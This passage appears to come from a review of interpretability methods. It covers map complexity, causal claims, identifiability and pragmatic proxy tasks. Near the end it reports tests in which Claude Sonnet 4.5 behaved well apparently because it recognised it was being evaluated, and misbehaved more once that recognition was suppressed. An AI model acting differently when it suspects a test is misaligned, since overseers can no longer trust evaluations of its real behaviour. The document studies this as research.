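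They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but their most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two comparisons gave the same answer. With linear maps, the results of the comparisons were easier to locate in the earlier layers than in the third. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps, so a finding about where a network stores something can depend on the map. The most complex map still scored above 80% on networks with random weights.

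A perfect map may exist but be hard to find. One algorithm for the comparison task copies the first item and does the rest in one step. This algorithm scored about 50% with every kind of map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect their non-linear map was too small. On the task with John and Mary, the map failed when the test sentences used names that did not appear in its training sentences.

### What could justify a simple map

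The obvious reply to the theorem is to allow only simple maps, though researchers then have to justify that restriction. A rotation can't hold a large lookup table, so if a rotation passes the test, the network is probably doing more of the computation.

One justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information along directions or in flat subspaces. The evidence for it is mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models represent days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix, although a looser version of the hypothesis allows features with several dimensions. The justification can also be circular, because a researcher who assumes that features are linear in order to run the test can't use a good score to show that they are.

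Another justification is that a weak map has less capacity to do the task itself. This requires no theory of how networks store information, but it doesn't determine how weak the map should be. Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a complex probe can learn a property that the network doesn't use. They proposed limits on memorisation, penalties for complexity and graphs of accuracy against complexity, but never agreed on a standard. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the Pythia model's own accuracy, so it may have been doing part of the task.

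Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because of their results but admit they can't justify this formally. They recommend deciding case by case. Two of their experiments suggest a more practical rule, to fit the same map to a network with random weights and to test the map on new names or other unfamiliar inputs. Their most complex maps would have failed both checks. A map that passes could still be wrong. Being linear doesn't guarantee that a map is right either, since the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 were linear.

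### Stating what a claim assumes

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should state more explicitly what their evidence can support. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by the kind of evidence they need: observation, intervention or a counterfactual about a particular case. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
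|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | An observer can tell from this layer whether the model will refuse | This layer computes refusal |
| Replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal in the conditions tested | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect extends to new attacks |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse a request it had granted | The change works for that request | The same change works for other requests |

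Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, as when a paper calls something "the circuit" after showing only that changing it affects the output. The result reflects loose wording more than errors, because they judged the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers often use loosely.

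The line between interventions and counterfactuals is also less sharp for networks than for people. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different treatment. Joshi and colleagues leave open when such a rerun settles a counterfactual claim. It can show how the change affects the network's output on that prompt, but finding one change that works doesn't rule out others.

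Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result would establish the causal claim. In activation patching, for instance, researchers assume that the patched parts include every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate a normally silent one, and that the score measures the right behaviour. Researchers who treat SAE features as the units of a computation assume that the SAE has recovered the network's own features and that these don't split into simpler ones. As evidence against both SAE assumptions, Lin and Liu cite a finding that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

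They propose that a paper should say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, how it identifies the cause. It should then list its assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. Economists already work this way, and although they still disagree about causes, readers can see which assumption they disagree about.

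Lin and Liu first audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six partly discussed them. Five papers treated a good score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so to some extent. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, clearly separated them.

A second audit covered 30 papers, with two people coding each one. Like the first, it found no paper with a section on assumptions, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they could hardly have found one. The number of papers that treated a score as causal support was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between coders. The smaller audit is therefore better evidence, but Lin and Liu chose its papers deliberately and only one person coded them.

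Lin and Liu are also a little hard on the indirect-object paper, which they criticise for not stating that its circuit includes every pathway. Wang and colleagues used their completeness criterion to test for missing backups and reported gaps, but their paper did not address the possibility that patching activates a silent pathway. A list of assumptions would have made that omission easier to notice, though Lin and Liu accept that such lists could become boilerplate.

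### One true mechanism or a useful estimate

Researchers disagree about what to do when several explanations pass the same tests. Some still want to find the mechanism the network actually uses. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding networks and cites progress towards simpler circuits that remain rigorously faithful. It argues that knowing the mechanism makes it easier to tell what is happening when several hypotheses fit.

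Méloux and colleagues suggest addressing non-identifiability by requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out. They don't think a preference for simplicity is enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra neuron. In their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

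Joshi and colleagues look to methods that come with proofs of identifiability. One such method trains a dictionary on pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that changed, though not their order or scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it can't separate them. Researchers therefore have to check that their data meet the proof's conditions.

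It may also be impossible to find a single true explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the problem to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

In their later paper on dead salmons, which includes the false alarm in a random BERT model, Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first specifies the questions that the explanation should answer, the forms that it may take and a way to measure its errors. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error:

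error of e = average over questions q of the distance between the network's answer to q and e's answer to q

The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. The three algorithms for adding digits would tie if the questions covered only swaps and outputs. The researcher could break the tie by asking about individual neurons or restricting the allowed explanations.

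This view allows different explanations for different purposes, but once a researcher has chosen a purpose, which explanation is best is a factual question. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to report their uncertainty over explanations. If a thousand circuits fit equally well, researchers should report the whole set, or whatever its members have in common, because reporting only one circuit hides most of the uncertainty.

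Others would judge interpretability by what it allows people to do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took this position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses a practical goal and measures progress on a proxy task, an objective test meant to track that goal.

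The post's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognises tests to do this.

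### How the pragmatic approach tries to avoid a new bad proxy

A task score is still a proxy, so researchers could end up optimising it at the expense of the real goal. The DeepMind team advises researchers to ask in advance whether success on the task would make them believe they had made progress towards the goal, and to choose another task if it wouldn't. They also advise trying simple methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and building something more complex only when those fail.

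The team learned this partly from its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but couldn't say what a given improvement meant for people using SAEs. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose additional safeguards. They would compare interpretability methods with ordinary ones such as prompting and fine-tuning, which often steer language models better. They also want evidence that a result carries over to other settings and that an intervention changes the intended behaviour without damaging others. A method that passes one check only because that check is flawed is less likely to pass the rest, although a researcher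 who tries enough methods may still find one that does.

Joshi and colleagues reply that this leaves the problem of identifiability in place. Success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would do well on the task but fail at the real goal. The disappointing SAE classifiers are an example, since their training data didn't determine which features would remain useful elsewhere. The DeepMind team's rule depends on researchers noticing in advance when a proxy task fails to rule out such explanations, which is difficult when they already believe in the method.

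A practical result can be enough when it is itself the goal, as when a method finds errors that people can then check. The Sonnet experiment needs more, because its purpose was to learn how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The 8% figure measures that behavior only if subtracting the direction had no other effect that made the model misbehave.
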